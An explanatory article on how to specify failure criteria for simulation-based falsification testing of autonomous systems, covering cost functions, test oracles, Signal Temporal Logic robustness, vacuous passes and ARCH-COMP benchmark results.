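# Specifying failure criteria for falsification testing of autonomous systems

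## What a failure criterion does in falsification testing

Falsification testing looks for faults in autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, aircraft autopilots and robot arms, by using a simulator to search for situations where the system breaks a requirement. A tester first states what the system must or must never do. A search program then sets up a situation (other traffic, obstacles, weather, sensor noise), simulates it, measures how close the system came to breaking the requirement, and uses the result to choose the next situation. A run in which the system breaks the requirement is a counterexample, which engineers can replay to look for the cause.

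The results of this procedure depend on the failure criterion, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. The search returns runs that meet the criterion, even if no engineer would call them failures, and it misses real failures that don't meet it.

### The problem in symbols

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a widely used statement of the problem. Cyber-physical systems are software-controlled machines, and "black-box" means that the tester cannot see inside the system or cannot usefully reason about its internals. The system under test is M, and the environment E is everything around it that affects a run. An adversary, in practice the search program, picks a disturbance at each time step, and x is the sequence of disturbances. Simulating M in E under x produces a sequence of states,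 the trajectory f(x). The requirement is a property ψ, which a trajectory either satisfies, written f(x) ∈ ψ, or violates, written f(x) ∉ ψ. Falsification is the search for any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

M and E stay fixed, so any difference between runs comes from x. The tester chooses what goes into x. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues test a simulated car by moving obstacles around on a track. They don't feed it invented sensor readings, because what a car's sensor picks up depends on where the car has already driven.

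"Failure" here means only a violation of ψ. Reliability engineers use the word for the moment when a component can no longer do its job. *Co-simulation-based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) gives both senses. A car can violate ψ with every part working, or satisfy it despite a dead sensor.

Formal verification instead tries to prove that f(x) ∈ ψ for every x. Such a proof covers cases no one thought to test, but it is often out of reach. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the problem is undecidable for many practical systems, meaning that no algorithm can settle every instance. Corso and colleagues add that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large. Falsification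 gives up the proof to handle such systems. One counterexample establishes that the system violates ψ, but a search that finds none establishes much less. A summary of the survey from the Stanford AI Lab lists as a question for further research how much confidence such a search justifies.

Estimating a failure probability requires a model p(x) of how likely each sequence of disturbances is in real use, which falsification can do without, and it usually requires far more runs. Suppose the true failure probability is q. The chance that N independent runs drawn from the model all pass is then (1 − q)^N. If q is one in a million, that chance drops below 5 percent only after about three million runs. Corso and colleagues describe importance sampling, which can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common and then weighting the results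 to correct for it. A falsifier's hit rate can't be used as the estimate because the falsifier searches for failures, so ten failures in a hundred runs does not mean a failure rate of 10 percent. The survey also covers a third task, between falsification and probability estimation, which is to find the failure with the highest p(x).

### Why testers use a simulator

The reasons for testing in simulation are mostly practical. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulation as the de facto approach for driving systems because time, resources and law severely limit physical tests. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 247 papers on robot testing, also cites repeatability, cost and the fact that simulated collisions cause no damage.

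Falsifiers are usually measured by the number of runs they need to find the first counterexample, because simulated runs still take time. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation of a drone flight that reached the faulty condition took over 24 seconds. At that rate, the three million clean runs above would take one machine more than two years. A reduced model that kept only the behaviour relevant to the requirement took under half a second per run.

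Low-fidelity simulation can miss failures. In *SimFusion* (2026), a low-fidelity simulator ran more tests than a high-fidelity one but found fewer failures. A method that combined them found on average about 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity simulator alone. Some failures are caused by the simulator rather than the system, so *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it recurs in all three of the simulators used. This is a sensible filter, although three simulators could share a flaw.

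### One function, three jobs

When failures are rare, picking x at random wastes most of the runs. Testers therefore guide the search with a cost function c(x), which is computed from the trajectory and should fall as the run gets closer to failure. Corso and colleagues require that c(x) ≥ ε exactly when f(x) ∈ ψ, where ε is a safety threshold. Falsification then means minimising c(x) until it drops below ε.

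This condition constrains the function only at the threshold. For example, if c(x) is 1 for every run that satisfies the property and 0 for every run that violates it, and ε is 1, the condition holds, but a passing run provides no information about where to search next. Elimelech and colleagues use a pass-or-fail check of this kind, which they call "status", so their method needs another way to direct the search. It builds each new test by making a small change to an earlier one.

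A failure criterion often has to determine whether a run failed, guide the search, and show the engineer which failure occurred. A function can do the first very well and the other two poorly. One example is the smallest distance between two vehicles, which the survey calls "miss distance" and lists as a common choice for collision avoidance.

Say that a driverless car must never come within half a metre of another car. Then c(x) is the smallest gap during the run and ε is 0.5 metres. Every run begins with the two cars waiting at a red light, 2 metres apart. Here are five invented runs:

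| What happened | Smallest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful drive | 2.0 m, at the light | Pass |
| Car ahead brakes hard at 90 km/h; test car stops 2.5 m behind it | 2.0 m, at the light | Pass |
| Slow queue; test car rolls to a gentle stop | 1.2 m | Pass |
| Test car brakes late and hits the car ahead | 0 m | Fail |
| Test car stands still; car ahead reverses into it | 0 m | Fail |

All five verdicts are correct, but the scores are a bad guide for the search. An engineer would want to push the emergency stop further, with a slightly wetter road or a slightly later warning, yet it scores the same as the uneventful drive because the smallest gap in both runs is the one at the light. The harmless queue scores lower than both, so a search that follows the score will mostly explore slow queues.

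Both failures score zero. One suggests a defect in the braking, and the other is a collision that the test car could hardly have avoided. If scenarios with reversing cars are the easiest way to reach zero, a search that restarts after each failure it finds may well return them repeatedly.

A tester can use different functions for different purposes. For example, the tester can use the gap to decide the verdict, guide the search with another quantity, such as the gap divided by the closing speed, and separately record which car struck which. This requires writing more definitions and keeping them consistent. Problems tend to arise when testers combine several aims in a single number. To favour likely failures, Corso and colleagues give the objective c(x) − λp(x), where λ sets the weight on likelihood. If the smallest gap is 0.6 metres and λp(x) is 0.2, the combined value is 0.4, which is below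 the half-metre threshold even though the cars never came that close. The combined value may still guide the search well, but the verdict has to be based on the gap alone.

### The test oracle problem

The verdict was easy to reach in the example, but in practice nobody knows how to automate it in many cases. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure, human or automatic, that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978 and sort 694 later publications by where the oracle comes from. In 317 it comes from a formal specification, in 245 it is derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and in 76 it relies on obvious signs of trouble like a crash. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, which usually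 means that a person has to check the outputs. They observe that decades of progress in generating test inputs did not solve the problem of checking the outputs. Falsification has the same limitation, because a better search finds violations of ψ faster whether or not ψ is the right criterion.

The problem is worse for robots because several different responses can all be correct, as Chur and colleagues note; a robot may pass a chair on the left or on the right. Ready-made tests are also scarce. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) reports that in a standard collection of real robot-software defects, only 15 of 156 runtime bugs came with a test that exercised them.

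Without a safety specification, testers can still treat software crashes as failures, but this can miss most bugs. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* that their group at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years, most of which came without a testable safety specification. In one that had a specification, an unmanned ground vehicle, they found 27 distinct bugs, and looking only for software crashes would have missed 22 of them. For cars, a common stopgap is a criterion that a computer can easily measure. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes going out of bounds (leaving the lane) as a widely used pass-or-fail rule.

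An oracle can also check many properties and still miss a failure. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes a simulated aircraft that had to circle a fixed point. It flew a stable, correctly shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles away from that point. A suite of holding-pattern tests passed because they all checked the order of the pattern's legs, not the aircraft's position.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every run it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts every acceptable run. In general, no oracle can be both. In falsification, an unsound oracle is the more serious problem for safety because it misses failures. An incomplete oracle raises false alarms, which are more of a nuisance in falsification than in ordinary testing. A falsifier searches for the lowest objective value it can find, so it will return a false alarm if that is the easiest way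 to get below ε.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Requirements come in two logical kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as a robot hitting a person. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the table. A finite run can refute a safety property, because nothing that happens later undoes the collision, but it can't refute a liveness property, because a robot that has not arrived after ten minutes might still arrive later. Corso and colleagues therefore treat counterexamples as a tool for safety properties and note that showing a liveness violation takes a formal argument.

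The usual way around this problem is to add a deadline. One of the survey's examples of a safety property requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. Because of the deadline, a single run can violate this property, even though it resembles a liveness property. The deadline also becomes part of the definition of failure, so the choice of 100 seconds has to be justified, because a car that arrives one second late counts as a counterexample.

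Leaving out the "eventually" half is tempting but risky, because a robot that stands still satisfies "no collision". Tuzikov guarded against this when grading repairs to robot software by also checking that the robot still did things it had done before. Elimelech and colleagues use one formula that requires their car both to reach the end of the track and never to touch an obstacle or the shoulder. Combining the two halves affects the search, because some falsifiers build a run piece by piece and check the requirement after each piece. This suits a property that holds until the moment it breaks. But a requirement to reach the end is unmet from the start of every run, good or bad, so those checks are uninformative until the run is over.

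### Why the requirement usually ends up as a formula

A tester could state the requirement in ordinary words, or show people recordings of runs and ask which they prefer. The survey calls both options "highly expressive". For example, most people understand "Drive considerately near cyclists", but few could write it as an equation. The survey says formal languages are still often preferable because they reduce ambiguity and let a computer score a trajectory efficiently. Efficient scoring is especially important in falsification, where every run needs a score before the search can choose the next one. Chur and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous requirement, that a restaurant robot "shall not crash into people". This wording leaves open whether brushing someone's sleeve counts as a crash, which a formula would have to specify.

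A precise failure criterion can still be wrong. For example, a program might check a drone's speed limit by testing its speed along each of two axes separately. With a limit of 5 metres per second, a drone moving at 4 along both axes would pass, although its overall speed is about 5.7. Zizyte and colleagues found a real case in ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform, where each component of the velocity stayed within the limit while the overall speed exceeded it.

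Specifying failure begins with writing down the requirement, most often in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order and timing of events. Software can then use the formula to compute a score called robustness. The tester must make sure that this score guides the search towards failures, then set aside failures the system could not have avoided, sort the rest into types and trace their causes. Where nobody can write a satisfactory formula, researchers have tried learning the criterion from people's judgements, or having language and vision models write or apply it. Whatever its source, the criterion itself needs testing before anyone acts on the results.

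## Writing the criterion as a temporal logic formula

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 to describe the order of events, and Ron Koymans added exact timing with metric temporal logic in 1990. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed and distance, and testers of cyber-physical systems use it widely.

### The parts of a formula

A simulator records each run as a set of signals, which are quantities that change over time. The smallest STL formula is an atomic condition, a comparison that is true or false at each moment, such as "speed ≤ 120". By convention it has the form h ≥ 0, where h is a number computed from the signals, so "speed ≤ 120" becomes "120 − speed ≥ 0".

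Larger formulas combine conditions with "not", "and", "or" and three time operators: G ("globally") means always, F ("finally") means eventually, and U means until. Each time operator has a window [a,b], measured in seconds after the evaluation time t. The table defines each operator and gives the rule for its robustness ρ, the score that guides the search.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
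|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h is at least 0 at t | the value of h at t |
| not A | A does not hold | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| G[a,b] A | A holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | the smallest ρ(A) in the window |
| F[a,b] A | A holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | the largest ρ(A) in the window |
| A U[a,b] B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds from t until then | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ρ(B) at that moment and the lowest ρ(A) up to it; then the largest of these |

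For example, (speed < 30) U[0,60] (past the school) requires a car to stay below 30 until it has passed the school, and to pass it within a minute. A car that parks outside the school violates the formula because it never passes the school.

Operators can be nested, and their order matters. F[0,30] G[0,20] (speed > 100) requires the car to stay above 100 for 20 seconds, starting at some point in the first 30 seconds. Swapping F and G gives G[0,30] F[0,20] (speed > 100), which only requires the car to be above 100 at least once in every 20-second window that starts in the first 30 seconds. The time windows add up, so either formula needs a run of at least 50 seconds.

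### From a formula to a number

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through a standard example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The simulator returns the road speed, the engine speed and the gear. The requirement, known as AT1, is that speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

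The atomic condition gives 120 − speed at each moment, and "always" takes the smallest of these values over the first 20 seconds. The robustness is therefore 120 minus the highest speed in that window.

A test input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, each evenly spaced over a 50-second run, with interpolation between them. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window. The robustness is about +0.4 and the run passes, even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 at second 20, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample. The two runs are identical until the third throttle point, at about 16.7 seconds, so the verdicts differ because of the last few seconds of the window.

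The sign of the robustness shows whether a run passes or fails, unless the robustness is exactly zero. AT1 is a benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems of this kind. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) write AT1 with "speed < 120" instead of "speed ≤ 120" in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. A car that peaks at exactly 120 has a robustness of zero under both versions, but it passes with "≤" and fails with "<".

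*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) scores each atomic condition by the distance between the current values and the nearest values that would change its truth. With this scoring, any trajectory that always differs from the original by less than the size of the robustness gets the same verdict. In the AT1 example, any run whose speed always stays less than 0.4 away from the passing run's speed must also pass. This guarantee depends on the choice of h. Replacing 120 − speed with ten times that amount leaves every verdict unchanged but multiplies the apparent margin by ten.

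An example from aviation uses "not" and "and". Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Corso and colleagues write the requirement that this never happens as

G[0,∞] not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations. The part in brackets scores the smaller of 500 − d_h and 100 − d_v. "Not" reverses the sign, which leaves the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. At 450 feet horizontally and 150 vertically, that is the larger of −50 and +50, so the aircraft are safe by 50 feet. At 450 and 60 it is the larger of −50 and −40, and the run fails with −40.

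Writing G[0,∞] (d_h ≥ 500 and d_v ≥ 100) instead would be a mistake, because that formula requires both separations at all times. Two airliners at the same altitude and ten miles apart would violate it. A falsifier would find counterexamples almost at once, and nearly all of them would be useless. The mistake is easy to make because the formula reads naturally as "keep 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically".

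### How the wording decides what the search finds

Small changes to a threshold can make failures much harder to find. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a controller must hold a levitating magnet near a target position, within a tolerance that grows with the target value. Under one of the competition's two sets of input rules, random search found a counterexample in all ten trials when the growth coefficient was 0.03, and in none when it was 0.04. The logic gives no basis for preferring either value, so the choice has to depend on what the magnet is for.

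Rounding a value near a threshold can also change whether a counterexample is accepted. Some fuel-control requirements in the same set apply only while the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. Khandait and colleagues report that the validation program rejected some counterexamples because the export to a file had rounded throttle angles slightly below 61.2 up to exactly 61.2.

Time windows need similar care. AT1 counts a speed of 121 for a tenth of a second as a failure, but not a speed of 150 at second 21. If short excesses are acceptable, the formula has to allow for them. For example, a car violates G[0,18] F[0,2] (speed ≤ 120) only if it stays above 120 for two full seconds. How a program samples time can also matter. FalCAuN, one of the competing tools, reads signals only at set points, several tenths of a second to several seconds apart. If a condition comes true briefly between two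 points, an "eventually" requirement holds in the full record but fails in the sampled one. The validators could not confirm some of FalCAuN's counterexamples for this reason.

A single wrong connective can make a requirement impossible to violate. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who already knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a vehicle's speed will, at some time in the first 30 seconds, go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One answered with

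F[0,30] ((speed > 100) → G[0,20] (speed > 100))

where the arrow means "if … then". If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the whole formula holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the "then" part holds at the start. Every possible run therefore passes. A falsifier given this formula would use up its whole budget and report no failures. With "and" in place of the arrow, the formula is correct.

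Such errors are fairly common. Dokhanchi and colleagues also checked 87 formulas that engineers and academics had produced with a graphical tool. Five were always true or always false, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that could never affect the verdict. The other 68 had none of these defects, but a formula can pass all three checks and still express the wrong requirement. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a user who misunderstands a formula has no safeguard, because the software applies the formula as written.

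Asking a colleague to read the formula may be an unreliable way to check it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a given STL formula would win a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

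The participants usually judged valid formulas correctly but were usually wrong about formulas that allowed the team to lose. This is worrying for falsification, where the dangerous mistake is to approve a requirement that a failing run can satisfy. But only 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, so the result is weaker evidence about specialists who review requirements for a system they know well.

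### Vacuous passes and impossible requirements

Many requirements have the form "if A then B". STL treats this as "not A, or B", so the robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). A run in which A never happens passes automatically, which is called a vacuous pass.

The ARCH-COMP requirement AT6a is a good illustration. If engine speed stays below 3000 rpm for 30 seconds, then road speed must stay below 35 for the first 4:

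(G[0,30] (engine speed < 3000)) → (G[0,4] (road speed < 35))

Take a run in which the engine reaches 4000 rpm. The "if" part scores 3000 − 4000 = −1000, so the whole formula scores at least +1000, whatever the road speed. The car could reach 60 within four seconds, which scores −25 on the "then" part, and the run would still pass with +1000. A counterexample has to break the speed limit while the engine stays slow. With a peak of 2900 rpm and a road speed of 36, the robustness is the larger of −100 and −1, which is −1. (Comparing revolutions with road speed in this way creates a problem of scale, which the next section covers.)

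The two windows in AT6a also have different lengths, so a car that exceeds 35 in second 3 still passes if its engine reaches 3000 rpm in second 25. If the requirement is meant to stop a gently driven car from picking up speed too fast, a burst of throttle 22 seconds later probably shouldn't make the car pass.

Software can detect vacuous passes by checking a second formula on the same run. Dokhanchi and colleagues construct this formula automatically. It states that A, the "if" part of the requirement, never held at any moment when it could have affected the verdict. Suppose the requirement is that any request in the first 5 seconds gets an acknowledgement within 10 seconds. The second formula is then "no request arrives in the first 5 seconds", and a run that satisfies it has not tested the requirement. In a nested formula, the time windows add up, so an "if" inside a G[4,6] inside a G[1,2]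 matters only from second 5 to second 8. Dokhanchi and colleagues recommend reporting vacuous runs to the tester, because a long search without a counterexample gives little reassurance if most of its runs were vacuous.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes for ship navigation in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. They trained controllers to follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In their version of the rules, once an encounter with another vessel has lasted 60 seconds, the give-way vessel must change course within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150. A run without an encounter passes vacuously.

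A baseline controller trained on random scenarios complied in 95.7 percent of its test runs, but in only 78.3 percent of the runs that involved an encounter, which made up just 21 percent of the total. Three other controllers, trained on counterexamples from a falsifier, did hardly better overall, at 96.3 to 96.6 percent, but complied in 89.2 to 90.0 percent of encounters. The gap between the baseline and the others was wider in scenarios that the falsifiers had generated. The baseline complied in 57.6 percent of these runs overall and 35.9 percent of those with encounters, compared with at least 86.7 and 71.7 percent for the other controllers.

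The non-vacuous figures also need care, because a ship's own steering partly determines whether an encounter develops, so the controllers were not graded on the same encounters. A ship that keeps well clear of others has also done nothing wrong. Müller and colleagues therefore report the frequency of encounters alongside the compliance rates. They also report whether the ship reached its destination, which the rule does not cover. The baseline did so in 75.1 percent of the random scenarios, and the controllers trained on counterexamples in only 44 to 47 percent.

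Vacuity affects the search as well as the statistics, because a single robustness value does not show whether A or B is keeping the score high. Müller and colleagues score the two parts separately, using an existing extension of STL. The search first looks for a scenario with an encounter, then for one in which the ship also breaks the rule. A large constant added to every vacuous score ensures that any scenario with an encounter ranks ahead of all those without one.

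The opposite problem is a set of requirements that no run can satisfy. Müller and colleagues used only two vessels because a third can create contradictory duties. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and at the same time give way to one crossing its path, so anything it does is a counterexample. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes checking the consistency of STL requirements efficiently as an important open problem.

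### What the ARCH-COMP requirements cover

Researchers often use the ARCH-COMP benchmarks to compare falsifiers, so their requirements influence what counts as success in the field. The table paraphrases the main 2026 formulas from Khandait and colleagues. The last column lists some of what the formulas leave unspecified.

| System | Main requirements | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | Limits on road speed and engine speed; no gear change within 2.5 seconds of the last | Steering, traffic, stopping; a parked car satisfies AT1 |
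| Engine fuel control | Small error in the air–fuel ratio between seconds 11 and 50 | The first 11 seconds; faults, which the rules switch off |
| Levitating magnet | After a deviation, return to near the target within 2 seconds and stay for 1 | How far the magnet swings in the meantime |
| Five cars in a line | Upper and lower limits on the gaps between cars | Lanes, pedestrians, comfort |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Altitude above 0 for 15 seconds | Safety margin, strain on pilot and airframe, anything after second 15 |
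| Steam condenser | Pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to 35 | The first 30 seconds |
| Pacemaker | At most 15 paced beats in 10 seconds, and at least 8 | The spacing of the beats |

There are also five synthetic benchmarks. A program generated each model to go with a formula, and the signals have no physical meaning.

The F-16 requirement is the shortest and has obvious omissions. An aircraft passes even if it clears the ground by only one foot, or is about to crash at second 16. Among the car requirements, CC1 only forbids a gap of more than 40 between the fourth and fifth cars, so a collision between them satisfies it, and anyone who tested CC1 alone would miss the crash. CCx covers this case by requiring a gap of more than 7.5 between all neighbouring cars for 50 seconds.

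These gaps are reasonable in a competition, which needs short formulas that every tool can read and a referee can check. They are a problem only if someone treats good benchmark results as evidence that a tool would handle a real product's requirements. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and Miremadi partly address the gaps in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which provides a public set of 17 large STL specifications structured like those used in industry.

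None of the ARCH-COMP requirements involves a camera, a pedestrian or a passenger, partly because such requirements are much harder to write.

### Requirements that resist the form

STL can express almost any criterion, because an atomic condition can use any function that turns signals into a number. The difficulty is finding that function. For example, nobody can write an equation over pixel values that is positive exactly when an image contains a pedestrian.

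Tuncali and colleagues get around this by working in simulation, where the simulator already has the position of every object. One of their requirements is that a sensor must detect a visible obstacle within a set time. The formula holds if, whenever an object is visible to the sensor but undetected, the sensor detects it or the object goes out of view within that time. Another requirement limits how long the estimated position of an object may be badly wrong. Both formulas compare the car's perception with the simulator's record, so neither can be applied to ordinary road footage until someone has labelled it.

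Tuncali and colleagues also require that a car should not brake hard unnecessarily or too often. "Too often" is easy to express, as three releases of the brake in quick succession, but words like "unnecessarily" are harder. For this, they use a simple prediction that every object keeps its current speed and rate of turn. Braking at more than half force for longer than a set time is a violation if this prediction shows no collision. If a child is standing still at the kerb, looking at a ball in the road, the prediction shows no collision. A car that brakes hard for several seconds therefore violates the requirement, even though most people would call that good driving.

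Causes are difficult to specify for a similar reason. Tuncali and colleagues want to rule out sensor faults that lead to crashes, but an STL formula can only describe what happened and when. Their formula therefore forbids a collision shortly after a period of poor detection. They acknowledge that a violation suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the poor detection caused the collision.

With courtesy, people may not even agree on which quantities to measure. The rules at sea pose a milder version of this problem, since a ship that gives way must change course "detectably". Müller and colleagues turned that into a 20-degree turn, which is workable because the rule is meant to make the other ship notice. For a car behind a cyclist, a tester could set a minimum distance and a maximum closing speed, but a car could satisfy both and still be discourteous, for example by following at exactly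 the permitted distance for two miles while revving its engine.

How well a task is done is often even harder to capture in a formula. Suppose a robot has to fold a shirt neatly. A formula can require the robot to finish within two minutes and the shirt to fit inside a rectangle of a certain size. But a crumpled shirt pressed into that rectangle would also pass, and a thickness limit would exclude only the thicker bundles.

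## When the robustness score misleads the search

An STL formula can express exactly what the engineer meant and still produce a robustness score that guides the search badly. The sign of the score shows whether a run passed or failed, but most runs in a search pass, so only the differences between positive scores can guide it. Those differences depend on the units of the signals, on which condition sets the minimum or maximum, and on whether the signals change smoothly.

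### Large units

AT6a, the requirement that a car whose engine stays below 3000 rpm must also keep its speed below 35 for the first 4 seconds, has the robustness

max(peak rpm − 3000, 35 − peak speed in the first 4 seconds)

A run is a counterexample only if both parts are negative. The table compares two runs with the same peak engine speed. The last column shows the maximum after dividing the rpm part by 5000 and the speed part by 100.

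| Peaks (rpm, speed) | rpm part | Speed part | Robustness | Robustness after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3050, 30 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 3050, 45 | 50 | −10 | 50 | 0.01 |

The second run already breaks the speed limit and would be a counterexample if its engine speed were slightly lower. The first run would need both a lower engine speed and a higher vehicle speed. An engineer would start from the second run, but the two runs have the same ordinary robustness score. After the division, the second run ranks closer to failure.

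Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. In one of their examples, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine speed is above 4000 rpm. The rpm part of the score can be in the thousands while the speed part stays in the tens. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour turns 4000 into 240,000 and makes the imbalance sixty times worse without changing the car or the requirement. They note that most industrial specifications have the form "whenever A happens, B must follow", so the problem is likely to be common.

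Normalisation doesn't change whether a run passes or fails, but the tester has to know roughly what range each signal covers to choose divisors such as 5000 and 100. Dividing rpm by 500 instead would give both runs a score of 0.1, so they would tie again. The relevant range may also differ from the one in the manual, since a car that can reach 200 might never get past 60 in its first four seconds. A tester can estimate the ranges from earlier runs, but the estimates change as the search reaches more extreme behaviour, and the tester then has to recalculate the old scores.

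### Conditions that hide one another

Even with well-chosen units, the score is still the maximum of its parts. With the same divisors, if two runs both peak at 3050 rpm but one reaches a speed of 45 and the other 60, both score 0.01 because the rpm part is the larger one in each, so the score doesn't steer the search toward the faster run.

Ernst and Fejlek (2024) show in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* that adding a condition to a requirement can stop a search from finding counterexamples. They used CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that repeatedly samples a group of inputs and shifts its sampling towards the best of them. The requirement was that whenever the engine reaches 4770 rpm, it must stay above 1000 rpm for the next second. CMA-ES found a counterexample in 12 of 50 attempts, each with 2,500 simulations. Ernst and Fejlek then joined a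 second requirement, about speed, to the first with "and". Any run that broke the original requirement also broke the combined one, so the problem was no harder in principle. But CMA-ES found no counterexamples in 50 attempts at the combined requirement, because the added condition had changed the score that guided the search.

The time operators hide information in the same way, since "always" keeps only the worst moment of a run.

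### Flat regions and gears

Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example*, map a case where the worst moment is useless. A test car with adaptive cruise control follows another car for 30 seconds. The tester chooses how hard the car in front accelerates and how hard it brakes, and Ramezani and colleagues simulated 400 combinations. When the front car accelerates hard and hardly brakes, it pulls away from the test car, which has a set speed of 30 metres per second. The margin is then smallest at time zero, before anything has happened. All the runs in that corner of the map therefore get the same score, and an optimiser that starts there cannot tell which way to go. (The invented cars at the red light had the same defect.)

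A robustness score based on a discrete signal is flat almost everywhere. If a condition scores "third gear or higher" as gear − 3, a car in second gear scores −1 whether it is about to change up or has only just left first. Ernst and Fejlek tried to falsify a requirement that is violated when the car exceeds a speed of 50 in the first 10 seconds, is in first gear at some point in the next 10, and reaches fourth gear in the last 10. CMA-ES found no counterexample in ten attempts, almost always stopping at once because neighbouring inputs had identical scores. Simple hill climbing found one in six attempts out of ten because it accepts steps that leave the score unchanged, so it can cross a flat region to reach its edge.

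### How the 2026 tools did on AT6a

Researchers have tried many remedies. They improve the search and leave the definition of failure unchanged, since the original formula still gives the verdict.

Ramezani and colleagues depart from this rule once, by requiring the gap to stay above a minimum computed from both cars' speeds and braking abilities, rather than merely above zero. They report that this makes falsification significantly easier, but it also lets a run count as a failure without a collision. In one of their runs, the gap became too small at about 14 seconds and the cars collided at about 22. If the front car had eased off its brakes in between, the run would have been a counterexample with no crash. The stricter requirement may well be better, but choosing it is a decision about safety, and a tester should not make it just to speed up the search.

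Results from ARCH-COMP 2026 allow a rough comparison of the remedies. The table gives the mean number of simulations each tool needed to falsify AT6a under the competition's fixed input format, as reported by Khandait and colleagues. Every tool succeeded in all ten trials.

| Tool | What guides the search | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Nothing | 156.6 |
| ARIsTEO | Robustness, searched first on a fast approximate model | 269.9 |
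| FlexiFal | Robustness, as predicted by a decision tree | 228.0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Robustness of all the transmission requirements together | 304.5 |
| ForeSee | Robustness of selected parts of the formula | 108.2 |
| ATheNA | Robustness mixed with a hand-written score | 130.9 |
| CRLFal | A reward at each step for contributing to a violation | 33.8 |
| GLLMPro | A language model that sees past robustness values | 30.7 |

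Three tools that follow robustness did worse on average than random sampling. This fits the scale problem but doesn't prove that it was the cause. Ψ-TaLiRo searched for violations of ten requirements on one budget, so its figure includes work on the other nine. ARIsTEO's median was 91, against 138 for random sampling, so a few very long trials account for its high mean. Random sampling's own mean of 156.6 is uncertain by roughly 50 either way after ten trials, because the standard deviation of the number of runs it needs is about as large as the mean. On this requirement alone, only CRLFal and GLLMPro are clearly better than random sampling.

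### Changing the arithmetic

The most direct remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum in the score. Ramezani and colleagues examined a score called MARV, which averages the margin over time as long as the run passes. In the corner where the ordinary score was flat, MARV still varied because it rose as the cars moved further apart. Both scores gave the same pass or fail result in all 400 runs. The researchers did not test whether a search using MARV needs fewer simulations.

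Averaging can also hide a near miss. Suppose one run keeps a gap of 20 metres for 30 seconds, and another keeps 40 metres for 29 seconds and then drops to 1 metre for the last second. The average gaps are 20 and 38.7 metres, so the run that almost ended in a crash looks much safer.

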